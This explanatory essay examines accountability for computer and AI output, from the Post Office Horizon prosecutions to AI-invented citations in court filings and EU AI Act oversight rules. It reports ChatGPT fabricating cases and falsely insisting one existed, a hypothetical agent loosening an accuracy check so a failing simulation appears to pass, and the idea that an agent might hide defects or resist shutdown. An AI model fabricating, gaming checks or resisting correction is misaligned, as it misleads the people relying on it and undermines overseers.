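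The Post Office charged her with theft and false accounting. She admitted false accounting and denied theft. At her trial in October 2010 she had an expert witness, Charles McLachlan, which most sub-postmasters did not. He suggested several ways Horizon might have caused the shortfall, but he depended on the Post Office and Fujitsu for the records he needed to test them. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more records, and asked the court to halt the case when they did not get them. The judges refused. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had worked on Horizon for years, testified for the prosecution and rejected McLachlan's suggestions.

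The trial judge reminded the jury that there was no direct evidence of Misra taking any money. The prosecution had no camera footage, had found nothing incriminating in her home, and had offered no evidence about her bank accounts. The jury still convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison when she was eight weeks pregnant. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would deter other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

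### From proving that a computer worked to presuming it

Ten years earlier, the prosecution would have had to show that Horizon was working. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use a computer's records as evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly at all relevant times, and that any fault had not affected the output, according to the summary in *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), republished on the site Parallel Parliament.

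The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by people entering the wrong data, which the section did little to prevent. Systems were also becoming too complex for a witness to vouch for easily, and a party might need records from a computer that belonged to someone else. The section applied unevenly, since an expert could base an opinion on computer output that would not itself have been admissible. The courts had also already made the test easy to pass. In a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills were working.

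The commission proposed that courts presume a computer had been working unless there was evidence to the contrary, as they already did for mechanical instruments such as traffic lights. If the defendant produced such evidence, the prosecution would have to prove that the computer was reliable.

The Post Office supported the change. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* quotes the Post Office's reply to the commission's 1995 consultation, in which it called the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and said the defence could always argue that a machine was faulty. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon in its branches.

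In *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (2020), four computer specialists, Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas, criticised the commission's reasoning. Littlewood had shown in the 1990s that passing a test is weak evidence that aircraft software is free of rare failures. Large programs always contain faults, and one may give correct results for years until an unusual sequence of inputs triggers a fault. Unlike a broken traffic light, which is usually easy to spot, the program may show no sign on the screen that anything is wrong. The question of whether a computer was "operating properly" therefore has no useful yes or no answer. Ladkin and his colleagues concluded that section 69 and the presumption that replaced it were unrealistic for the same reason.

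The prosecutor at Misra's trial made the same mistake as the commission when he argued to the jury that if the computer had gone wrong, she would have known, either from the screen or from the printouts she used when checking her stock.

### Twenty shortfalls

The jury also heard that Horizon was a tried and tested system in use at thousands of post offices. Even if that was true, it was little evidence that Horizon had worked correctly at West Byfleet.

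Suppose that in a given year, theft causes a shortfall at ten of 10,000 branches, and a software fault causes one at another ten. If the Post Office prosecutes all 20 sub-postmasters, half of them will be innocent. This is true even though Horizon works correctly at 99.9 percent of branches, which sounds like excellent evidence against a defendant.

The mistake is to move from "software faults are rare" to "this shortfall is unlikely to be a software fault". Theft is rare too, and once a shortfall has appeared, the two rare causes have to be compared with each other. If t is the rate of shortfalls from theft and f the rate from faults, the chance that a given shortfall is theft is

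t/(t + f)

The next table keeps theft at 1 in 1,000 and changes only the software.

| Branches with no software fault | False shortfalls | Thefts | Chance that a shortfall is theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 10 | 91% |

Even in the last row, one defendant in 11 would be innocent, which is hard to reconcile with proof beyond reasonable doubt. The table also leaves out honest mistakes, such as giving a customer too much change. If these caused another ten shortfalls, the 50 percent in the middle row would fall to 33 percent.

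Other evidence can separate the thieves from the innocent. Suppose a proper search would turn up unexplained cash or spending for half of the thieves and none of the innocent. If investigators search and find nothing, five of the ten thieves and all ten innocent people remain under suspicion, so the chance of theft drops from one half to one third. Finding no trace of the money should therefore have made the Post Office doubt the shortfall. Without such a search, the chance of theft stays at one half.

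Nobody could have put real numbers into this calculation at the time, because the Post Office did not treat software faults as a likely cause and so never counted them properly. But it did have one warning, a sharp rise in convictions. Computer Weekly reports an average of six convictions of branch managers a year in the seven years before Horizon, followed by a rise of 766 percent, which would mean about 52 a year. A better accounting system may catch thieves whom paper records missed, so the rise did not prove that Horizon was wrong. Still, such a large rise after the new software was installed should have led the Post Office to check the software.

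### The records that defendants needed

More than 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. The High Court judge, Peter Fraser, considered 29 suspected bugs in his December 2019 *Horizon Issues* judgment and found that faults in Horizon had repeatedly caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He held that the original system, which Misra had used, was "not remotely robust". He thought its 2010 replacement was better but still doubtful, and a version introduced in 2017 far more reliable.

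Because of one bug, a user could follow the instructions and still appear to owe money. In 2015 a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not move on after she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts now showed that the branch had received £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 similar duplications at 88 branches over five years. Most had been noticed and corrected, but the fault had remained in Horizon since 2010.

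Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. In the original system, a transaction inserted this way could look as though someone at the branch had entered it. The Post Office had denied for years that such remote access was possible. Given this finding, a jury could no longer assume that a sub-postmaster had entered everything recorded under her name, though it does not mean that Fujitsu's staff altered Misra's accounts.

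Fujitsu's support staff kept a *known error log*, with thousands of entries describing problems and how to deal with them. It was an obvious place to look for an explanation of a shortfall. In the litigation, the Post Office first questioned whether the log existed, then called it irrelevant, then said it belonged to Fujitsu. The claimants' expert eventually obtained it and used it to trace many of the bugs.

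Three days before Misra's trial began, a colleague emailed the Post Office's lawyers a note by Jenkins about a newly found bug that made discrepancies disappear from branch accounts, so that the accounts seemed to balance when they did not. The bug was in the 2010 version of Horizon, so it could not have caused her losses. But it contradicted the prosecutor's claim that a user would notice a fault, and nobody gave the note to the defence.

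In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that Jenkins had known of bugs and not mentioned them in his evidence, and that it should not use him as a witness again. Misra and the other convicted sub-postmasters did not learn of Clarke's advice for another seven years. Jenkins has since told the public inquiry that he did not understand the duties of an expert witness.

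The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction on 23 April 2021, along with 38 others. It held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made fair trials impossible, and that the prosecutions were an affront to justice. The Post Office had treated a shortfall reported by an unreliable system as a real loss, and then left the accused to prove that no loss had occurred.

### How much the presumption mattered

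The repeal of section 69 does not seem to fully explain these convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, from Post Office Scandal, a website that has followed the affair closely, reports no known sub-postmaster's case, civil or criminal, in which anyone quoted the presumption. Misra's jury heard a Fujitsu engineer say that Horizon worked and an independent expert raise doubts, so it did not simply presume that the system was reliable. Under section 69 the Post Office could have called the same engineer, and he would probably have satisfied the court.

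Some convictions came before the repeal of section 69. In the 1990s some branches used an earlier accounting program called Capture, and the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters over shortfalls in its figures too. The Labour peer Lord Beamish told Parliament that June Tooby represented herself in court and explained why she thought Capture was wrong, but the judge would not listen.

The presumption still did harm, mainly to defendants who never reached a contested trial. Few could afford an expert, and many pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison. A prosecutor's threats can be much more frightening when it does not have to prove its figures. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls rebutting the presumption "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive", especially in private prosecutions. The defendant needs evidence of a fault before the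 prosecution has to prove that the computer was working properly, but that evidence is in the files of the prosecution or its supplier. A request for those files is easy to dismiss as a fishing expedition if the defendant cannot say which fault she is looking for.

Access to records therefore matters more than the wording of the presumption. Section 69 required the computer's owner to vouch for it but gave the defendant no means of checking whether the owner was right.

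### Clearing the convictions and finding who was responsible

In May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once, without any court having to review the individual cases. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act covers people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland who worked in branches using Horizon, and Scotland passed its own law. Some of those cleared were presumably guilty, and ministers accepted that in order to clear the rest quickly. This was a reasonable choice, since after so many years there was often no evidence left to distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

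The Act left out prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which brought about 100 cases over alleged benefit fraud. A review of these cases was still unfinished in July 2026, according to *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Flinders, 2026). The Act also left out the Capture convictions, the first of which has gone to the Court of Appeal. Flinders's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* reports that the Post Office was opposing the appeals in June.

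Compensation has gone much further than punishment. Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* reports that more than £1.2 billion has been paid to 9,100 people. Many of them were never prosecuted by the Post Office but had repaid false shortfalls or lost their branches. The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, covered compensation and the harm people had suffered. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal. He also concluded that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

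He left the question of who was to blame for a later volume. In June 2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that this volume would be published in September at the earliest, and that even September was unlikely. The police are waiting for it before they recommend charges. By the summer of 2025 they were investigating more than 45 people and regarded seven as main suspects, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*.

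One of the few formal steps against an individual concerns events after the scandal. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the solicitors' regulator has referred Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's top lawyer from 2015 to 2019, to a disciplinary tribunal for failing to give oral evidence to the inquiry. She lives in Australia, and Williams could not compel her to attend. Misra went to prison less than three years after the audit of her branch, but well over a decade later, no one has decided how far each of the people who ran, defended and relied on the system whose data was used against her was responsible.

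### What a new rule would cost

In January 2025 the government asked for views on the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) acknowledged that the principles were more than 20 years old and that the law had to keep up. The call for evidence closed that April, and by March 2026 the government had not proposed a new law.

Successive governments have given the same reason for caution about changing the rule. Baroness Kidron, who has tried to change it in several bills, quoted two of the ministers who had refused her, one from each main party, in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026). Both said that computer evidence now appears in almost every type of case, so a stricter rule could delay them all. Kidron answered that exempting computers from scrutiny becomes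 harder to justify as courts depend on them more.

The ministers are right about the drawbacks of the simplest reform, reinstating section 69, which Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in February 2026. Prosecutors would have to show that a phone company's billing system or a shop's tills had worked, even when nobody doubted it. Some guilty defendants would blame the computer to wear the prosecution down. The certificates might also be as empty as the one Knight Capital's chief executive signed before his firm's trading software ran out of control.

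Chakrabarti withdrew that amendment and returned in March with a better one, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) for 10 March. It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Most ordinary records would pass under the first two conditions with almost no extra work. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters for many years, added that the minister had sent him examples of stricter rules abroad, and noted that criminal justice still functions in those countries. France, for instance, requires parties to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German systems must meet formal test protocols.

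The amendment's weak point is that it relies on people to challenge computer evidence. Kidron asked in the same debate how they could do this without proper access to the system that produced it. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021), by the barrister Paul Marshall and several computer specialists, including Ladkin and his three co-authors, had suggested an answer. The party relying on the computer would first hand over its error logs, its records of changes to the system and any audits. It would have to prove that no fault had affected the evidence only if these records revealed a problem or did not exist. A well-run organisation already keeps such records, so the first step should be fairly cheap. That step would also have given Misra's expert the known error log in 2010.

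Courts could limit the cost further by considering what the computer evidence is used to prove. Phone location data might place a suspect near a burglary, but the victim's broken window is separate evidence that the burglary happened. In many Horizon cases, the computer's figure was the only evidence of a crime. Automatic disclosure makes most sense in cases like those, because an undetected fault could mean that no crime took place.

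Chakrabarti withdrew her second amendment after the minister, Baroness Levitt, offered a narrower remedy through the rules of criminal procedure, and the bill became law with the presumption intact. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record members' worry about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer was working. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate, but *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the committee made in June, did not include them.

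According to the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026), the draft is meant to encourage compliance with conditions that the law already imposes. One of these, in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, requires proof that information a person supplied was accurate if a machine's output depends on it. This would help if a clerk had typed in the wrong amount, but not at Dalmellington, where the sub-postmaster entered the right amount, £8,000, and the software counted it four times.

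## Invented citations in court filings and who answers for them

Seema Misra could not check Horizon's figures because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records she needed. Lawyers who use AI for research can check its citations much more easily. They support their arguments with *authorities*, mostly earlier court decisions, and anyone can look up whether a decision exists. Even so, lawyers in many countries have filed papers citing decisions that an AI model made up.

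### A case called Varghese

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that Mata had missed a treaty's two-year deadline. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted earlier decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses this deadline. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT for some, believing it was a "super search engine", and it produced cases that did not exist.

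Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases it cited, as Judge P. Kevin Castel recounts in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed the research was sound.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz could not find *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* either, but assumed that ChatGPT had got it from somewhere. When Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, LoDuca and Schwartz submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The *Varghese* excerpt starts with a man's death, moves on to a different man who could not board an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it replied that *Varghese* "does indeed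 exist" and named two databases that supposedly held it.

Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. He also made the lawyers write to Mata (Inner City Press, 2023) and to each judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed a fake opinion. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools. He found bad faith because the two men had avoided learning the truth and then misled the court, and he wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had confessed in March.

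In June 2025 the High Court dealt with two English cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In the first, a barrister suing a London council had cited five authorities that did not exist. Regan (2025) notes in *The insider* that nobody has given an accepted explanation of where they came from. In the second, a man suing Qatar National Bank had done his own research, partly with AI. His solicitor filed it without checking, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error*, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators.

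LoDuca and the solicitor had each trusted a person who had trusted a chatbot. John Hardwig argued that a chain of reliance must end with someone who has the evidence, but neither of these chains did.

### More than 2,000 decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on *hallucinations*, the plausible but false material that AI models sometimes produce. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. People without lawyers accounted for 885 of the American entries. Entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*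 (2026), a barrister's separate tally for the United Kingdom, includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

These figures do not show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. The count can also rise while the tools improve. If a model invents one citation in 1,000 and a lawyer cites 20 cases in each brief, the lawyer would file about 50 briefs, on average, before one contained a fake, and might well have stopped checking by then. At that rate, a country's courts would still receive many fakes.

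Courts have responded in very different ways:

- In Brooklyn, Judge Margo Brodie found in October 2026 that a lawyer had broken the rules by citing an invented case but imposed no sanction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026).
- A Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had spotted fabricated quotations asked Claude to correct them and filed the result unread. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course. The judge still granted part of his motion.
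- A federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each for more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements in a dispute about a fireworks show.
- Another appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months.
- An Oregon case cost a lawyer about $110,000 in penalties and the other side's costs.

Vaquill found that when courts ordered American lawyers to pay, the median amount was $3,000. Several judges have said they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had owned up promptly.

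One of the harshest sanctions for invented citations fell on a client that had not written the brief. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist. By his own account, he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and had never checked the citations himself. After the court questioned him, he filed two more papers with false citations. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge then entered judgment against his client without a trial and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 towards the other side's costs. The client can try to recover its loss by suing him.

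Judges have made the same mistake. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that in 2025 Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey each issued a ruling containing uncaught AI errors. Both withdrew their rulings and said that a junior staff member had used AI on a draft that had not gone through the usual review. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* adds that the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee publicly criticised them. An invented precedent may do more damage in a ruling than in a brief, since other courts can rely on the ruling, but the rule under which judges fine lawyers does not apply to judges.

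### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every brief. By presenting the brief, the lawyer certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing it, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". This duty continues as long as the lawyer relies on the brief. A court may punish a breach, but only as much as needed to deter others from doing the same.

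The signer can't pass this duty to someone else. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a signer may not leave the judgement to a partner or a trusted subordinate, and that courts could therefore punish only the signer. A 1993 amendment made law firms share the responsibility in most cases, but the signer's own duty remains. The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* describes a lawyer who let other people use his court login to file papers he had neither written nor read. The court treated that as abandoning a duty he could not delegate.

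The duty is also the same whatever tool the lawyer used. According to Keystone Law, a British tribunal that hears trade mark appeals has said that it makes no difference whether someone used AI to fabricate a citation. Because the duty is the same, the High Court could deal with the five fake authorities in *Ayinde* without establishing where they came from. Schwartz needed only to search for *Varghese* and take the failed search seriously. Castel did not expect him to know how a language model works.

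### Cheap checks and expensive ones

A rule like this works well when a check costs little. In *Flycatcher*, 46 of the 60 cases were genuine. If the lawyer had looked up ten at random, the chance that all ten were genuine would have been

(46/60) × (45/59) × … × (37/51) ≈ 0.05

At two minutes a search, checking ten of the 60 citations would have taken 20 minutes and had a 95 percent chance of exposing the problem. If only one of the 60 had been fake, ten searches would have had a one in six chance of finding it, so a careful signer has to look up every citation. Checking all 60 takes two hours, and a court can fairly punish a signer who doesn't do it.

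Searching for a cited decision shows only that it exists. Brodie held that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on. Reading 60 decisions at half an hour each would take 30 hours. To check whether the AI missed a decision that favours the other side, a lawyer may have to repeat the research, in which case the tool saves no time.

Better tools can shift errors from those a quick check catches to those that take longer to find. Research tools made for lawyers draw on databases of real decisions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading tools of this kind hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of their answers. Their count included answers that cited a real decision for something the decision does not say. Newer tools have probably improved, but a lawyer who only looks up case names will miss every error of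 that kind.

AI agents add to the difficulty. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Joe Patrice, a lawyer turned journalist, worries about products meant to do a legal job from start to finish. He expects even conscientious lawyers to miss mistakes in steps they took no part in. If checking such work properly took 300 hours, lawyers would have to either give up the tool or sign without a real check, much as Knight Capital's chief executive signed for trading controls that did not work.

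### Why a program can't answer for the brief

A program can do much of the work of reading a brief, checking the authorities it cites and approving it for filing. There are three main arguments that it cannot also take over the signer's accountability.

Nobody can hold a program to account in the usual way. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) follows Mark Bovens in treating accountability as explaining oneself, answering questions and facing a judgement. Schwartz and LoDuca explained themselves and answered questions at a hearing on 8 June 2023, and Castel gave his judgement two weeks later. LoDuca admitted under oath that, to get Schwartz more time, he had lied to the court about being on vacation. Schwartz had questioned ChatGPT too, but it had no duty to tell the truth and faced no penalty for repeating the invention.

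Another argument is that accountability affects decisions before any mistake happens. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that people make decisions knowing that they may lose money, standing or a career over a bad one. An AI system has none of these to lose. Its makers can retrain it or shut it down after a failure, but it did not weigh that threat when it acted. DeBardeleben imagines an agent that has to rescue a failing physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening an accuracy check, which would hide the problem the scientists need to see. A scientist tempted to do this knows that colleagues may find out.

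DeBardeleben largely accepts the objection that society makes companies liable for autopilots rather than holding the autopilots themselves to account. But he thinks liability settles who pays after a failure, and something else still has to stop the bad action beforehand. He proposes separating the process that suggests an action from the ones that approve and audit it.

The invented citations fit this argument poorly, because hundreds of lawyers filed them despite having a great deal to lose. DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure on people is often weak. Charlotin's list can't be used to estimate how many more fakes lawyers would file without that pressure, because it leaves out those who checked their briefs for fear of a fine.

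The last argument is that blame disperses unless someone fixes it in advance. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for software, and *Mata* illustrates all of them:

- *Many hands.* Schwartz wrote the brief, LoDuca signed it, and their firm had not paid for a research service that covered federal cases properly.
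- *Bugs.* People come to regard errors as a natural feature of software, as many now regard hallucinations.
- *The computer as scapegoat.* Schwartz told the court that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content".
- *Ownership without liability.* Software companies commonly disclaim responsibility for what their products do.

*Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself soon after launch in 1996 because its software tried to store a number too large for the space provided. The backup failed too, because it ran the same software. The loss came to about $370 million. Programmers, testers and managers could all have caught the fault, so no individual took the blame. Kroll adds that this was not necessarily a failure of accountability, since the European Space Agency was clearly responsible and changed how its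 engineers worked.

A signature overcomes the first three barriers because the lawyer who signs agrees in advance to answer for the whole brief. It does little about the fourth, because the company that made the chatbot usually doesn't pay when the lawyer does.

### The responsibility gap

Fixing responsibility in advance may be unfair to the person who takes it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody who deserves the blame for what a learning machine does. He held that people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they can control it and know enough about how it will behave. With an ordinary machine, the maker or the operator usually meets both conditions. But a machine that keeps changing its behaviour as it learns may do something that neither could have foreseen or prevented. Society then has to give up such machines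 or admit that its usual ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

There was no such gap in *Mata*. Neither lawyer could have predicted which cases ChatGPT would invent, but both were at fault for filing the brief, because they controlled whether it went to the court and could have found its errors first. A gap is more plausible when a machine's output takes effect immediately, as when a Waymo car drives into a closed lane, or when checking the output would take more time than anyone has.

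Some critics think people remain responsible even then. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) compares soldiers and doctors who use autonomous systems to dog handlers. A handler can't read the dog's mind, but can train with it, learn when it is unreliable and decide when to let it off the lead. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) argues that responsibility takes several forms, so a person may owe others an explanation or a change of practice without deserving punishment.

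These replies narrow the gap but don't quite close it. A handler may do everything right and still have a dog that bites for no reason anyone can find. It makes sense to demand an explanation from her, but it would be unfair to punish her, and her explanation would not undo the injury to the person who was bitten.

### Paying without blame

The law often separates payment from blame in such cases. Under *strict liability*, people must pay for harm even if they took every reasonable care. In England, for example, the keeper of a tiger is generally liable for injuries it causes, even if the cage was well built. Insurance can work similarly. Under a 2018 British law, when an insured driverless car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever else is liable.

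Strict liability, under which the client does not have to prove that anyone was negligent, can also encourage care. Suppose one brief in 1,000 contains an AI error that costs the client $100,000, and the law firm must always pay. The firm then expects to lose $100 per brief, so a check that catches half of these errors is worth buying at any price below $50 per brief. If the firm is insured, it has less reason to buy the check, unless the insurer charges careless firms more.

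However, payment works best for harm that somebody can measure and claim for. Castel listed other harms that no client would sue over. Fake cases waste judges' time and damage the reputations of the judges they name, and a future litigant might defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt that it is genuine. Compensation also doesn't explain what went wrong. Many sub-postmasters have been paid for their losses from Horizon but are still waiting to hear who was to blame.

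### Agents that can give an account

Cranefield and Oren would rather build software agents that can take part in accountability. Such an agent would keep certain records because someone might ask for them, answer questions about its conduct, point out mitigating circumstances and accept corrections. They also expect sanctions to work, since a rational agent would put more effort into a goal if failure could bring a penalty.

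DeBardeleben gives a good reason to be wary of sanctions. An agent that cared about its own future might hide its defects or resist being shut down. The other parts of the proposal do not depend on the agent fearing sanctions. If a research agent had to record where it found each authority, an invented one should have no source to record. The record would have to come from the database, though, because a model can invent a source as well as a case, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*. An accurate record would help a lawyer or a court find out what went wrong, but somebody would still have to compensate the client.

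### When the machine judges better

A more serious objection is that requiring a person's judgment can make the results worse. Suppose a program and a lawyer both decide whether each cited case supports the argument. The program is right 98 percent of the time and the lawyer 90 percent, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 citations, they would disagree about 116, and the program would be right about 98 of those. If the lawyer's view always prevailed, there would be 100 errors, compared with 20 if the program decided alone.

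Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Adding a person tended to help when the person was better at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

The objection is a good reason to let the program do the checking, but it does not show that the program should answer for the filing. The lawyer in this example should not overrule the program on instinct, but she could reread the 116 cases on which they disagree. If rereading always revealed the truth, only the two errors they had both made would remain, and she would have reread 116 cases instead of 1,000. She would then answer for the checking arrangement. A court could ask why the firm chose this program, how often it had been wrong on similar briefs, and what happened when someone disagreed with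 it. Holding her responsible would be fair only if she had the power to change the arrangement.

A Delaware judge came close to drawing this distinction in November 2026. Keckley (2026) reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* that three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief that cited false authorities, but only two received a $3,000 sanction. The third had been given the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

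### Six conditions and one brief

*Flycatcher* shows that having a person who answers is not enough, since the lawyer had signed his brief and the client still lost the case. Josiah Dykstra's *accountable partial understanding* describes what else is needed when nobody understands a system completely. Dykstra sets six necessary conditions. They were written for software security, with examples such as an update to an insulin pump, but they also suit a legal brief. In *Flycatcher*, they would have required roughly the following:

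- *Bounded scope and explicit assumptions.* The lawyer notes that someone has confirmed that all 60 cases exist and support the argument, but that nobody has searched independently for cases on the other side. The note also says which database the check relied on.
- *Inspectable evidence.* The file holds a copy of each decision with the relevant passage marked. An AI model's statement that the citations are correct does not count.
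- *Assigned responsibility.* One named lawyer accepts the evidence and signs.
- *Visible residual unknowns.* If two decisions are unavailable, the file says so, and the lawyer either finds them or removes them from the brief.
- *Actionability.* A supervising partner sees the list early enough to delay the filing, and the other side can look up each authority.
- *Temporal maintenance.* Someone checks again before the hearing, in case a higher court has overturned one of the decisions, and tells the court at once if an authority turns out to be false.

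The signature rule mainly meets the third condition and part of the sixth. It also requires a reasonable inquiry, but a court usually examines that inquiry only after something has gone wrong. Dykstra would have the lawyer create the evidence beforehand.

The second condition rules out what the *Flycatcher* lawyer did. Dykstra warns that two models with the same data and instructions provide redundancy but not real independence. Three rounds of AI review evidently left 14 fake citations in the brief. A database search is much simpler than a language model, but it does not share the model's tendency to invent cases.

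Completing the whole list could take longer than the research for a short, routine filing. But most of it is ordinary good practice, and a firm could do less for a letter than for a motion that might end the case. A bigger danger is that the file becomes a formality, as the Nimrod aircraft's safety case did. Dykstra therefore wants organisations to test their arrangements, and suggests two measures. *Evidence linkage* is whether someone can trace each claim to its evidence, its assumptions and a responsible person. *Invalidation latency* is how long the organisation takes to notice that something it relied on is no longer true. A law firm could test the first by putting a fake case in a draft to see whether anyone removes it, and taking it out if nobody does. For the second, it could pick a decision that a higher court has just overturned and time how long its lawyers take to correct the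 pending briefs that cite it.

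## The European Union's requirement of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems. It aims to have someone in place who can step in early, whereas a lawyer who signs a brief usually answers for it in court after something has gone wrong. High-risk systems include AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes, such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

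### What the overseer must be able to do

Consider a welfare office where an AI system recommends granting or refusing each claim and a caseworker makes the final decision. The Act calls the company that developed the system the *provider* and the office the *deployer*. Under the law's current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets the caseworker:

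- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- override or ignore the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

The office, as the deployer, must provide the caseworker who oversees the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The office must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell claimants that it uses AI to help decide their cases. If the office has reason to think the system is endangering people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the regulator.

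Laux and Ruschemeier think this division does not match the causes of automation bias. Only the provider has a duty to make overseers aware of the bias, but the bias also depends on the overseer's motivation and workplace. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the office decides how many claims the caseworker must finish in a morning. *Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025) argues that the two articles therefore work only if regulators apply them together.

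A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a station's cameras against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. As with two automated judges, the second check adds less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a lookalike who fools one person will often fool another.

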